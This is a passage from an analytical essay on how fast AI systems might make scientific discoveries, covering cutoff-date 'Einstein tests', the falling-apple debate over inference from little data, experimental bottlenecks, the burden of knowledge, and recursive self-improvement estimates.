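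Planck's case counts against the need for a body, but it fits their theory badly. In 1900 he was trying to account for new measurements of infrared radiation that disagreed with an earlier formula he had defended, so he had both data and a clear error to reduce. He was not trying to get rid of an infinity, since the complete classical formula dates from 1905.

Balani and Panda take their experimental evidence from another researcher, Ahmed Gamal Eldin, who measured how widely models spread probability across possible next words. The largest model he tested answered every familiar problem correctly but only 17% of the most unfamiliar ones, and its uncertainty hardly changed. This shows that the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to when it would be wrong, but not that the model was incapable of proposing a new rule. Errors can also have greater consequences for an AI system if it has to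 keep working until it passes a check. In the Fermat project, agents whose proofs failed in Lean had to try again, which used more computing power. Balani and Panda suggest building systems in which errors have physical consequences and testing whether those systems form better hypotheses, but they have not done so.

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that physicists moved from predicting patterns to finding laws and then general principles, while AI for physics has moved from programs that find equations to networks such as AlphaFold that predict without explaining. Its table of discoveries has a question mark where an AI system's new mathematical framework would go. But the paper attributes the trend in AI mainly to what people have chosen to build, so the trend is poor evidence about what AI systems could do if people designed them to look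 for general principles.

A model trained on old text could help settle this argument. According to Balani and Panda, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues object that a model may only appear to form hypotheses, because its training text already contains the explanations. If a model trained on text up to 1906, with no later text leaked in, proposed the equivalence principle, both this objection and Zahavy's would be much weaker.

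### What the cutoff date decides

A 1911 cutoff would not test Zahavy's claim, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907. A full collection of text up to 1911 would also include Riemann's geometry, Minkowski's spacetime, Laue's stress-energy tensor and Newcomb's figure for Mercury. The main missing idea would be that the metric's ten quantities are the gravitational field. A system that passed the test would have supplied that idea and combined it with the rest.

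This would still be a remarkable achievement. Abraham and Nordström had access to the same publications but did not find the theory, and Einstein needed four more years. But it would mostly be evidence that a system can combine existing results, and little evidence of whether it could do without them.

An 1850 cutoff would test whether a system could leap ahead of its field. To reach general relativity, the system would have to supply or work around Riemann's geometry, Maxwell's equations and the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which all came after 1850. Special relativity would be a fairer target, because there may be a short route to it from a symmetry principle and the speed of light in moving water. Fizeau had not yet published his measurement of that speed in 1850, but the rules of the Einstein Test would allow a system to ask for it. If the system did so and then derived the Lorentz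 transformation, it would be about half a century ahead of physics.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because an earlier cutoff leaves less text to learn from, so the model would probably be weaker as well as less informed. Examiners could learn more by giving credit for intermediate results. For example, a system that reached Maxwell's equations from text available in 1850 would have leapt about a decade ahead, even if it got no further.

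If a model ever passes one of these tests, researchers could train it again leaving out one earlier result, such as Fizeau's experiment or Lorentz's 1895 book, and see whether it still finds special relativity. They would also have to remove every later mention of that result. The comparison would show how much the discovery depended on the result, at least for that model. Historians can't make this comparison with people.

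## The falling apple: how much could be inferred from almost no data

A model trained on text from before 1911 would still start with everything physicists had published by then. In May 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a reasoner that starts with almost nothing. In *That Alien Message*, a short story with a commentary, he claimed that an ideal superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of ...", though it might still find Newton's theory more likely. He added that it might need only one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

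### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and physicists as good as Einstein are common. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, by a factor of exactly 256. The changes, read as ones and zeros, form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks.

Some physicists decide the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Others think it shows a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but none of the leading automata. A third grid gives information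 about accelerations and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders, who are slow-witted aliens, stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even this civilisation uses its data wastefully, and that real people waste far more. The laws of physics are short compared with an image. An ordinary webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits before compression. People who later debated the claim estimated the length of the laws at between 500 and 8,000 bits. On average, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 500 perfectly informative bits could pick out one law from 2⁵⁰⁰ equally likely candidates.

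Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of reasoning that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) says it explains why Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, works. The method considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A program then loses half its weight for every bit of data it leaves to chance, so its final weight depends on its length plus the number of those bits. A 1,000-bit program that predicts everything outweighs a 100-bit program that leaves 2,000 bits to chance by a factor of 2¹¹⁰⁰. Nobody could carry out the whole method, because it requires infinite computing power, but it sets a limit on what anyone could learn from given data.

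An early commenter objected that the people in the story had spent their lives in a rich world, where they had learned how to think. They also had their own calculus, geometry and physics. The story therefore makes it plausible that an experienced civilisation could learn a lot from a little new data, but it is less informative about a mind that has seen only an apple.

### How little data Einstein needed

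In *Einstein's Speed*, from the same series of essays, Yudkowsky gives Einstein as a real example. Apart from Mercury's orbit, Einstein had almost no data that contradicted Newton, and Yudkowsky says Einstein used the orbit only to check his answer. Einstein looked at what the known laws of physics had in common and asked what law of gravity would follow the same pattern.

Yudkowsky also imagines another Earth, where physicists keep the aether and add a correction for each new anomaly, such as Mercury's orbit or clocks that run fast in aeroplanes. Eventually someone unifies the corrections into Einstein's equations. People on that Earth would wrongly insist that nobody could have found the equations without all those experiments.

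This is a fair warning against treating the route that a field took as the only one. But the laws that Einstein compared summarized a great deal of data. Maxwell's equations condensed decades of experiments with magnets, coils and charges, and a reasoner that had seen only an apple would have no other laws to compare. Yudkowsky also claims that Einstein needed no further experimental evidence to correct his mistakes. That is true of new measurements, but the known figure for Mercury helped him see that his 1913 theory was wrong. Yudkowsky does warn that armchair reasoning has often failed, and that history mostly remembers the people who reasoned from little evidence and reached the right answer first.

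### Two apples and a breeze

In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply to the claim about the apple. Titotal takes the claim to mean that a superintelligence, using only these frames, would consider Newton's law of gravity very likely and general relativity reasonably likely.

titotal accepts that the first few frames contain a lot of information. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, spots near its centre move further than spots near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame reveals acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame falls 5.5 millimetres by the second and another 16.3 by the third. But once 20 frames have shown that the acceleration is constant, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

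Newton's law also says that the apples attract each other, and a webcam cannot show this. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Each apple would accelerate at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. With no other forces acting, each would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and they would collide after about 30 hours. (The reply gives less than a tenth of this acceleration and a collision after five days, apparently because titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass. The conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational pull between the apples. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side change the airflow, which could also push them together. To measure such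 an attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a rod hanging from a thin wire and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Many other laws would fit the video just as well. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. The grass is no better evidence, because its shape depends on its stiffness, density and internal structure, none of which the picture shows.

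Distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's requires precise astronomical measurements. The reply gives the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit as 38 arcseconds a century, Le Verrier's early estimate, instead of the accepted 43. The table assumes a webcam image 1,000 pixels wide that shows either a scene one metre across or 60 degrees of sky.

| Effect | Size | Rough limit of the webcam |
|---|---|---|
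| Movement of each apple towards the other in 10 seconds | 1.3 nanometres | 1 millimetre |
| Change in gravity over a one-metre drop | 3 parts in 10 million | 1 part in 100 |
| Mercury's unexplained shift in a century | 43 arcseconds | 216 arcseconds |
| Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge | 1.75 arcseconds | 216 arcseconds |

At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that both of its pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

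The spaceship is less of a problem for Yudkowsky than it seems. In Einstein's thought experiment with the box, objects also appear to fall because the observer is accelerating. A reasoner that considered both gravity and the spaceship, and noticed that every frame fit both explanations equally well, would already have part of the equivalence principle.

### Considering a theory and believing it

Several people defended Yudkowsky in the discussion under the reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* One of them pointed out that a person weighs perhaps three or four theories at a time, while a superintelligence could weigh a great many, including general relativity at a very small probability.

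This defence makes the claim easier to accept but less interesting. Solomonoff induction starts with every computable theory, so an ideal reasoner using it would have general relativity among its hypotheses before seeing an apple. The claim means something only if general relativity ranks high among those hypotheses.

Another defender argued that it might. General relativity predicts Newton's law to a very good approximation, so any evidence for that law supports both theories equally. Mercury's orbit is needed only to overturn a prior preference for Newton, and that preference may just reflect what people learn at school. Einstein's equations fit on one short line, and someone who had spent lifetimes studying Riemann's geometry might find curved space as natural as flat space.

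In reply, titotal said that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute, and that a program simulating a falling apple needs only a constant downward acceleration. The defender replied that a theory can be simple to state and hard to compute. This is correct, since Solomonoff's weights depend only on a program's length. Eventually titotal conceded that general relativity may be the simpler choice for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but not for someone with three frames. The defender did not want to argue for the claim about three frames.

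Neither side could settle which theory is shorter, because a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. A program of fixed length can translate one programming language into another, so a theory's lengths in the two languages can't differ by more than the length of that translator. But if the translator takes 1,000 bits, two ideal reasoners who use different languages can give the same theory starting weights that differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. More data would bring the reasoners closer together only where the theories make different predictions, and Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same thing for a falling apple.

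Zahavy doubts that a preference for short descriptions would have led to general relativity, even with Mercury's orbit in the data. A system with that preference might instead add an unseen planet such as Vulcan, which takes only about seven numbers to describe, six for its orbit and one for its mass.

### Describing the camera and the scene

To predict an image from a law of physics, the reasoner must also specify that there is a planet with apples on it and a camera pointing at one of them. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made the general point in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) that a theory must include the observer's location, or it may predict nothing. For example, a very short program can print every possible image, one after another. The webcam's frame is somewhere in the output, but specifying where takes about as many bits as the frame itself.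 *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states Hutter's rule as minimising the combined length of the theory and the description that locates the observer.

One participant in the discussion argued, without calculating, that the description of the scene would be far longer than the laws. An ideal reasoner might then accept more complicated laws than Newton's if they made the scene easier to describe. A defender guessed, also without calculating, that a megabyte would cover the scene and that a gigabyte of video would be enough to find the laws.

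Some invented numbers show how the choice between two theories depends on the amount of data. Suppose one theory describes only a red patch sliding down a grid faster and faster. It takes 300 bits to state, but leaves a million bits of detail unexplained in every new scene. Another theory, which describes matter, light, a planet and a camera, takes five million bits to state but leaves only 200,000 unexplained per scene. For one scene, the patch theory has the smaller total, about 1 million bits against 5.2 million. For seven scenes, the physical theory does, with 6.4 million against 7 million. Three frames of one falling apple amount to little more than one scene, so they favor the patch theory.

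Even after seven scenes, the winning theory need not include general relativity. One commenter argued that it would include more than Newton's mechanics, because real apples and grass depend on chemistry, which depends on deeper laws. titotal replied that the computer-generated apple needed no chemistry. But a graphics program produced that apple, and another participant thought that a full description of such a simulation would be longer than the laws of physics.

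### The cost of computing

Data can determine an answer that nobody can work out. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A map contains all the necessary information, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe will last. The example is weaker than it sounds, because clever methods can sometimes replace an enormous amount of computing. Mathematicians have used such methods to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points.

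Solomonoff's method has no such shortcut. Even if the laws of physics can be written in only 500 bits, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ programs of that length, and no physical computer could try them all. A real reasoner would have to form simpler concepts first and combine them, so it would depend on intermediate results as people do. The same essay argues that a mind can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. One commenter on the essay saw the apple as a theoretical ideal and the story, in which a civilisation of near-Einsteins spends decades studying a few megabytes of data, as more realistic.

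Machines have already found laws in small amounts of data. A 2009 post, *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, discusses one such program from Cornell University. The post argues that if a simple machine does easy tasks far better than people, we should think it more likely that a superintelligence could do hard ones, such as inferring laws from a falling apple. That is reasonable, but the adjustment should be small. The Cornell program worked from the measured motion of pendulums and similar devices, which people had chosen and tracked for it, so it did not have to discover from raw images that there were objects to measure.

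### What thought can replace

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for mathematical prerequisites. Riemann worked out his geometry decades before physicists had a use for it, and a mind with enough computing power could in principle do the same without any camera footage. In titotal's view, too, the mathematics would be no obstacle for a superintelligence.

More thought cannot make up for missing measurements. Ignatowski's symmetry argument, for example, gives the rule for combining speeds but not the value of the constant *k*, which determines the limiting speed. If nothing in the video moves faster than 3 metres per second and the camera measures speeds to within 1%, *k* could be anything from zero to about 0.001. There might be no limiting speed, or one as low as 30 metres per second. Light from the apple travels ten million times faster than that, but it doesn't help narrow the range because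 the frames do not show how long it took to arrive.

Reasoning can still reduce the number of measurements needed, since Fizeau's experiment alone would be enough to find *k*. A very capable mind might also notice that a measurement made for another purpose contains the number it needs.

No real AI system would be as short of data as the one with the webcam, as titotal also points out. A system that has read the physics literature already has the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the anomalous 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. It would have to wait only for measurements that nobody has made and that existing records can't replace.

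## Arguments about one very capable actor

In October 2014, an online reading group discussed what a very capable AI could do that the world's scientists could not. The group was reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far outperform people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the page with the group's notes and comments, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

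Greater speed, more minds and better thinking help with different tasks. Someone who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. In a research field, extra minds can work on separate problems at once, extra speed shortens every step that consists of thinking, and better thinking may reveal an alternative route. None of the three shortens an observation that has to run for four years.

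### Why more scientists have not meant much faster science

One participant argued that scientific output hardly grows with the number of scientists. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and far fewer intellectuals than today, yet it had Newton. The participant used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The participant attributed this to how science is organised, since scientists can read only so many papers and mostly read those that are already well known. If this is right, a million AI scientists would achieve little unless they were much better at absorbing each other's work.

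However, lists of great advances are a poor measure of scientific output. People who compile them tend to pick the most impressive discoveries of each period, and another participant pointed out that a modern discovery on such a list depends on many more layers of lesser discoveries than an older one does. The same participant doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

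Others thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One asked how many times anyone expects general relativity to be invented. Another, who had worked on graphene, described how the experiments changed. For the first paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, physicists put a sheet of graphene on a surface, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable experiment required placing a layer of boron nitride between two sheets, positioning the wires exactly and removing the surface underneath, all without damage. The participants never settled the matter, and one admitted that every proposed explanation fitted the facts.

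The participant who called knowledge partially ordered said that Einstein relied on results from dozens of other people, and that many of those results also took great insight. The participant added that some results take time however clever the researcher is. Engineers may have to run a new component for months to see whether it fails, doctors have to follow patients for years to learn all the effects of a drug, and astronomers may have to wait a decade for a rare event.

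Einstein's reliance on his predecessors shows how much work relativity required. That limits a person with one lifetime, but it would not stop an actor that could do the predecessors' work itself. The argument about waiting is stronger, because if a result logically depends on a new observation, no amount of intelligence can produce it before the observation is complete.

But this does not show how many results depend on such observations, or that slow observation is the only way to reach those results. For example, engineers often test components at high temperature so that the parts wear out in weeks instead of years. A rare event may also appear in old records that nobody has examined. And since everyone has to wait equally long for a new observation, the wait does not prevent one actor from getting ahead of the others.

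### A formula for the limit

Suppose a share *s* of the time a project takes cannot be shortened, and everything else goes *k* times faster. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time, so the gain is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law describes how the part of a task that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a ten-year project includes three years of unavoidable waiting, doing the other seven years of work 100 times faster reduces them to less than a month. The project still takes 3.07 years, so it is only about 3.3 times faster overall.

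| Share that cannot be shortened | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, so it applies to the longest chain and not to the total amount of work.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. It assumes that 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight that has to come step by step, and concludes that the forecast fits. With *s* at 10%, however, the forecast fits only at its ten-year end, and only if the routine part takes no time. If the routine part goes ten times faster, a century of work takes 19 years. Five years would require *s* to be 5% or less. The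 paper also treats insight as the part that cannot be sped up, although a very capable AI might speed up insight more than experiments.

### Shrinking the fixed share

The main reply to the formula is that *s* is not fixed, because researchers can redesign the slow steps. In the 1990s, American regulators began approving HIV drugs based on about six months of blood tests, instead of waiting to see which patients fell ill or died. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could match patients to clinical trials by reading their health records. This would shorten recruitment, but not the period for which doctors follow the patients afterwards.

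*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) mentions a more optimistic figure, a potential 100-fold acceleration. It says AI agents and robots could compress years of designing, making and testing molecules for drug discovery into weeks. By the formula, a 100-fold gain requires *s* to be below 1%, so a five-year project could include at most 18 days of unavoidable waiting. That is conceivable for some chemical tests, but not for clinical trials.

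In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) considers what would limit science if AI did almost all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people. He works at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory with large experimental facilities. Simulations can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them, but researchers need measurements to know when to trust a simulation. Automated laboratories can run experiments in quick succession, but they work best with standard samples and procedures and help less with field studies or unique observations.

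He also answers the objection that capable AI should make ideas easier to choose and check too. He agrees, but says a model still cannot use a measurement nobody has made. *Scaling Science* (2026) likewise predicts that the main bottleneck will move to evaluation and physical feedback as hypotheses become easier to produce. It adds that scientists publish their results selectively, which leaves AI systems with little evidence about when experiments fail. An actor that ran its own laboratories and recorded every failure would therefore have an advantage.

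Where *s* is close to zero, progress can already be very fast. DeBardeleben's example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest number of points a network can have when each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. With at most three links per point and two steps, the answer is 10. A public table gives the largest known networks for 126 versions of the problem. In 2026, up to 7 October, its log lists 192 new records in 80 of them. DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and does not prove that AI caused the increase.

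A better thinker could also reduce *s* by running fewer experiments. Suppose people need ten one-year experiments in a row to find something that works, and a better judge of ideas needs only three. The experiments then take three years instead of ten, although none of them runs any faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives some evidence that such savings are possible. It describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, and contributors said they spent most of the time on ideas that failed. The AI agents METR tested had made only small contributions.

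Estimates of *s* for particular technologies are rare. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to work out how long a very capable AI would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need.

### The burden of knowledge

Economists have better data than the reading group had on whether research is getting harder. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), Benjamin Jones examined 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among inventors whose ages he could find, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields.

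Jones's explanation is that people are born knowing nothing and have to learn existing knowledge before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must study longer or specialise more, and specialists need one another. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the design of the first microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. According to an account that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

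Bloom, Jones (Charles, another economist) and colleagues measured the result in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in other industries. Without the added researchers, the doublings would presumably have slowed, so the finding does not support the 2014 participant's claim that adding researchers achieves nothing.

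How much AI could help depends on why research has become harder. If the reason is that people must learn so much first, AI could remove most of the problem, because its builders can copy a trained model with everything it has learned. The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* argues that wasteful scientific institutions could explain the decline instead, and a single actor might avoid some of that waste too. But if the remaining discoveries are more difficult, as with graphene, an AI would face the same difficulty. The patent data fit Jones's explanation well but can't show how much of the decline it accounts for.

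In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold everything else back. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold the others back "weak links". He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

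### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is the field where fast progress could feed on itself, because better AI systems can help build even better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when this loop would be strong enough to accelerate progress without any growth in computing power or human staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is

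(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They estimate the third factor at 6.5, which means that 10% more efficiency adds about 0.6 points to the index. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

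They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points multiplies productivity by four, but reaching the threshold would have required multiplying it by more than nine. At the threshold, each improvement in efficiency would lead to another of the same size. At 9%, a 10% improvement eventually leads to another of about 5.5%, then one of 3%, and so on, for a total of about 24%.

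Cunningham and colleagues consider the calculation very rough. They think the reported factor of four is probably too high, which would make the true return lower. But they also think the return has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current figure. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

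AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how fast this skill, called research taste, improves as models become more capable, and put the result into an existing simulation of AI progress. The share of simulation runs in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The 88% figure depends on the rest of the simulation and on an assumption about the parts of research taste that nobody measured.

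AI research also depends on experiments, which take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. If testing better ideas requires ever larger experiments, a shortage of chips could slow AI research, as the need for trials in patients slows medicine. The acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as mathematics and programming. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models on its own everyday work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that scored highest on its index.

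### What the main participants expect

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thinks AI could greatly speed up the whole economy but doubts that one project would pull far ahead. His best reason is that most innovation consists of small improvements made in many places, so every organisation gets most of what it uses from others. The histories of ipilimumab and open heart surgery support him. However, his evidence comes from human organisations, which cannot copy their best members.

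Yudkowsky expects an AI that improves its own ability to make improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky's strongest argument comes from human evolution. Natural selection turned ape brains into human brains in a few million years, apparently without much more effort for each further gain, so returns to better thinking need not diminish. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. But the program can determine who won from the rules of Go, so *s* is practically zero, and most sciences have no such rules.

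Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, point out that once AI can do all AI research, a more efficient algorithm also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, progress in AI software then accelerates without new chips. They think past data make this plausible. The 9% estimate describes research that people still largely direct, so it does not refute them. Their case is weaker if experiments require more computing power as well as more researchers. According to a summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that improvements usually get harder to find, and that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than anyone has offered.

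Amodei accepts that experiments take time, so he predicts a century of progress in biology in five to ten years rather than one. His strongest reason for expecting this speed is that a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools and methods, account for much of the field's progress, and people could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in 1987, but didn't show until 2012 that the bacterial system behind them could be used to edit genes. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in this forecast, but his argument fits other cases, such as the paper on restoring the rhythm of dogs' hearts, which went unused for 31 years.

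The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that developers learn much of what they need only by using a technology in the real world, and that safety limits how quickly they can do so. Self-driving car companies, for example, had to show that their cars were safe in easy conditions before trying harder ones, and each stage produced data for the next. Their argument is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine and transport, but it applies much less to theoretical physics, where a correct theory can be useful before anyone builds a product with it.

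These people disagree more about where the bottlenecks are than about whether they exist. Amodei could be right about biology, and Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right about hospitals.

### One mind or many copies

An actor that runs many copies of an AI can work on the whole frontier at once, whereas a single mind, however fast, can think about only so much at a time. In the invented research programme with the results A to T, one researcher who was ten times faster than normal and could reach B by thought alone needed 1.3 years. Several copies of her would need 0.8 years, because they could work on A and B at the same time. After that, the only way to save more time would be to shorten the longest chain of dependent results.

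The number of copies could be very large. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a fixed number of AI researchers cannot sustain exponential growth, however capable they become, but greater efficiency acts like growth in their number.

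Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, replies that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds. Better tools raise the limit. Engineers with an accurate simulation of the factory, for example, could test many changes at once. AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which progress depends on how fast researchers improve the tools for working in parallel.

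Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. In the earlier example of 100 researchers with independent 1% chances, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes the discovery. If the 100 are copies that all succeed or all fail together, the chance is only 1%. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, and their owners could train them to differ.

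### Getting ahead and staying ahead

The reading group also distinguished the question of whether an organisation could rapidly become far more intelligent from the question of whether its rivals would fail to catch up. One participant suggested that a lead would last only if the leader could hide its key insights, the insights had an enormous effect in a very short time, or the rivals were unwilling to copy them.

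Leads tend to be short when rivals already have the same prerequisites. Poincaré had Einstein's equations in the same month as Einstein, and Baker's laboratory came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within eight months of seeing its results. The leading AI companies now have similar access to published research, and several can afford enormous computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

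Faster progress makes a short lead more valuable, however. If capability by some measure doubles every six months, an actor six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the actor 64 times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies could turn into large differences in power for this kind of reason.

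How long a lead lasts also depends on which prerequisites a rival lacks. DeBardeleben notes that a national laboratory has a special advantage on work that needs protected data or a unique facility, but not on problems that need only computers and public information. Rivals may rediscover a secret algorithm in a few months of thought. But if the leader has followed 10,000 patients for ten years and kept the data private, an equally capable rival that starts today may need ten years to collect its own, unless it finds another route.
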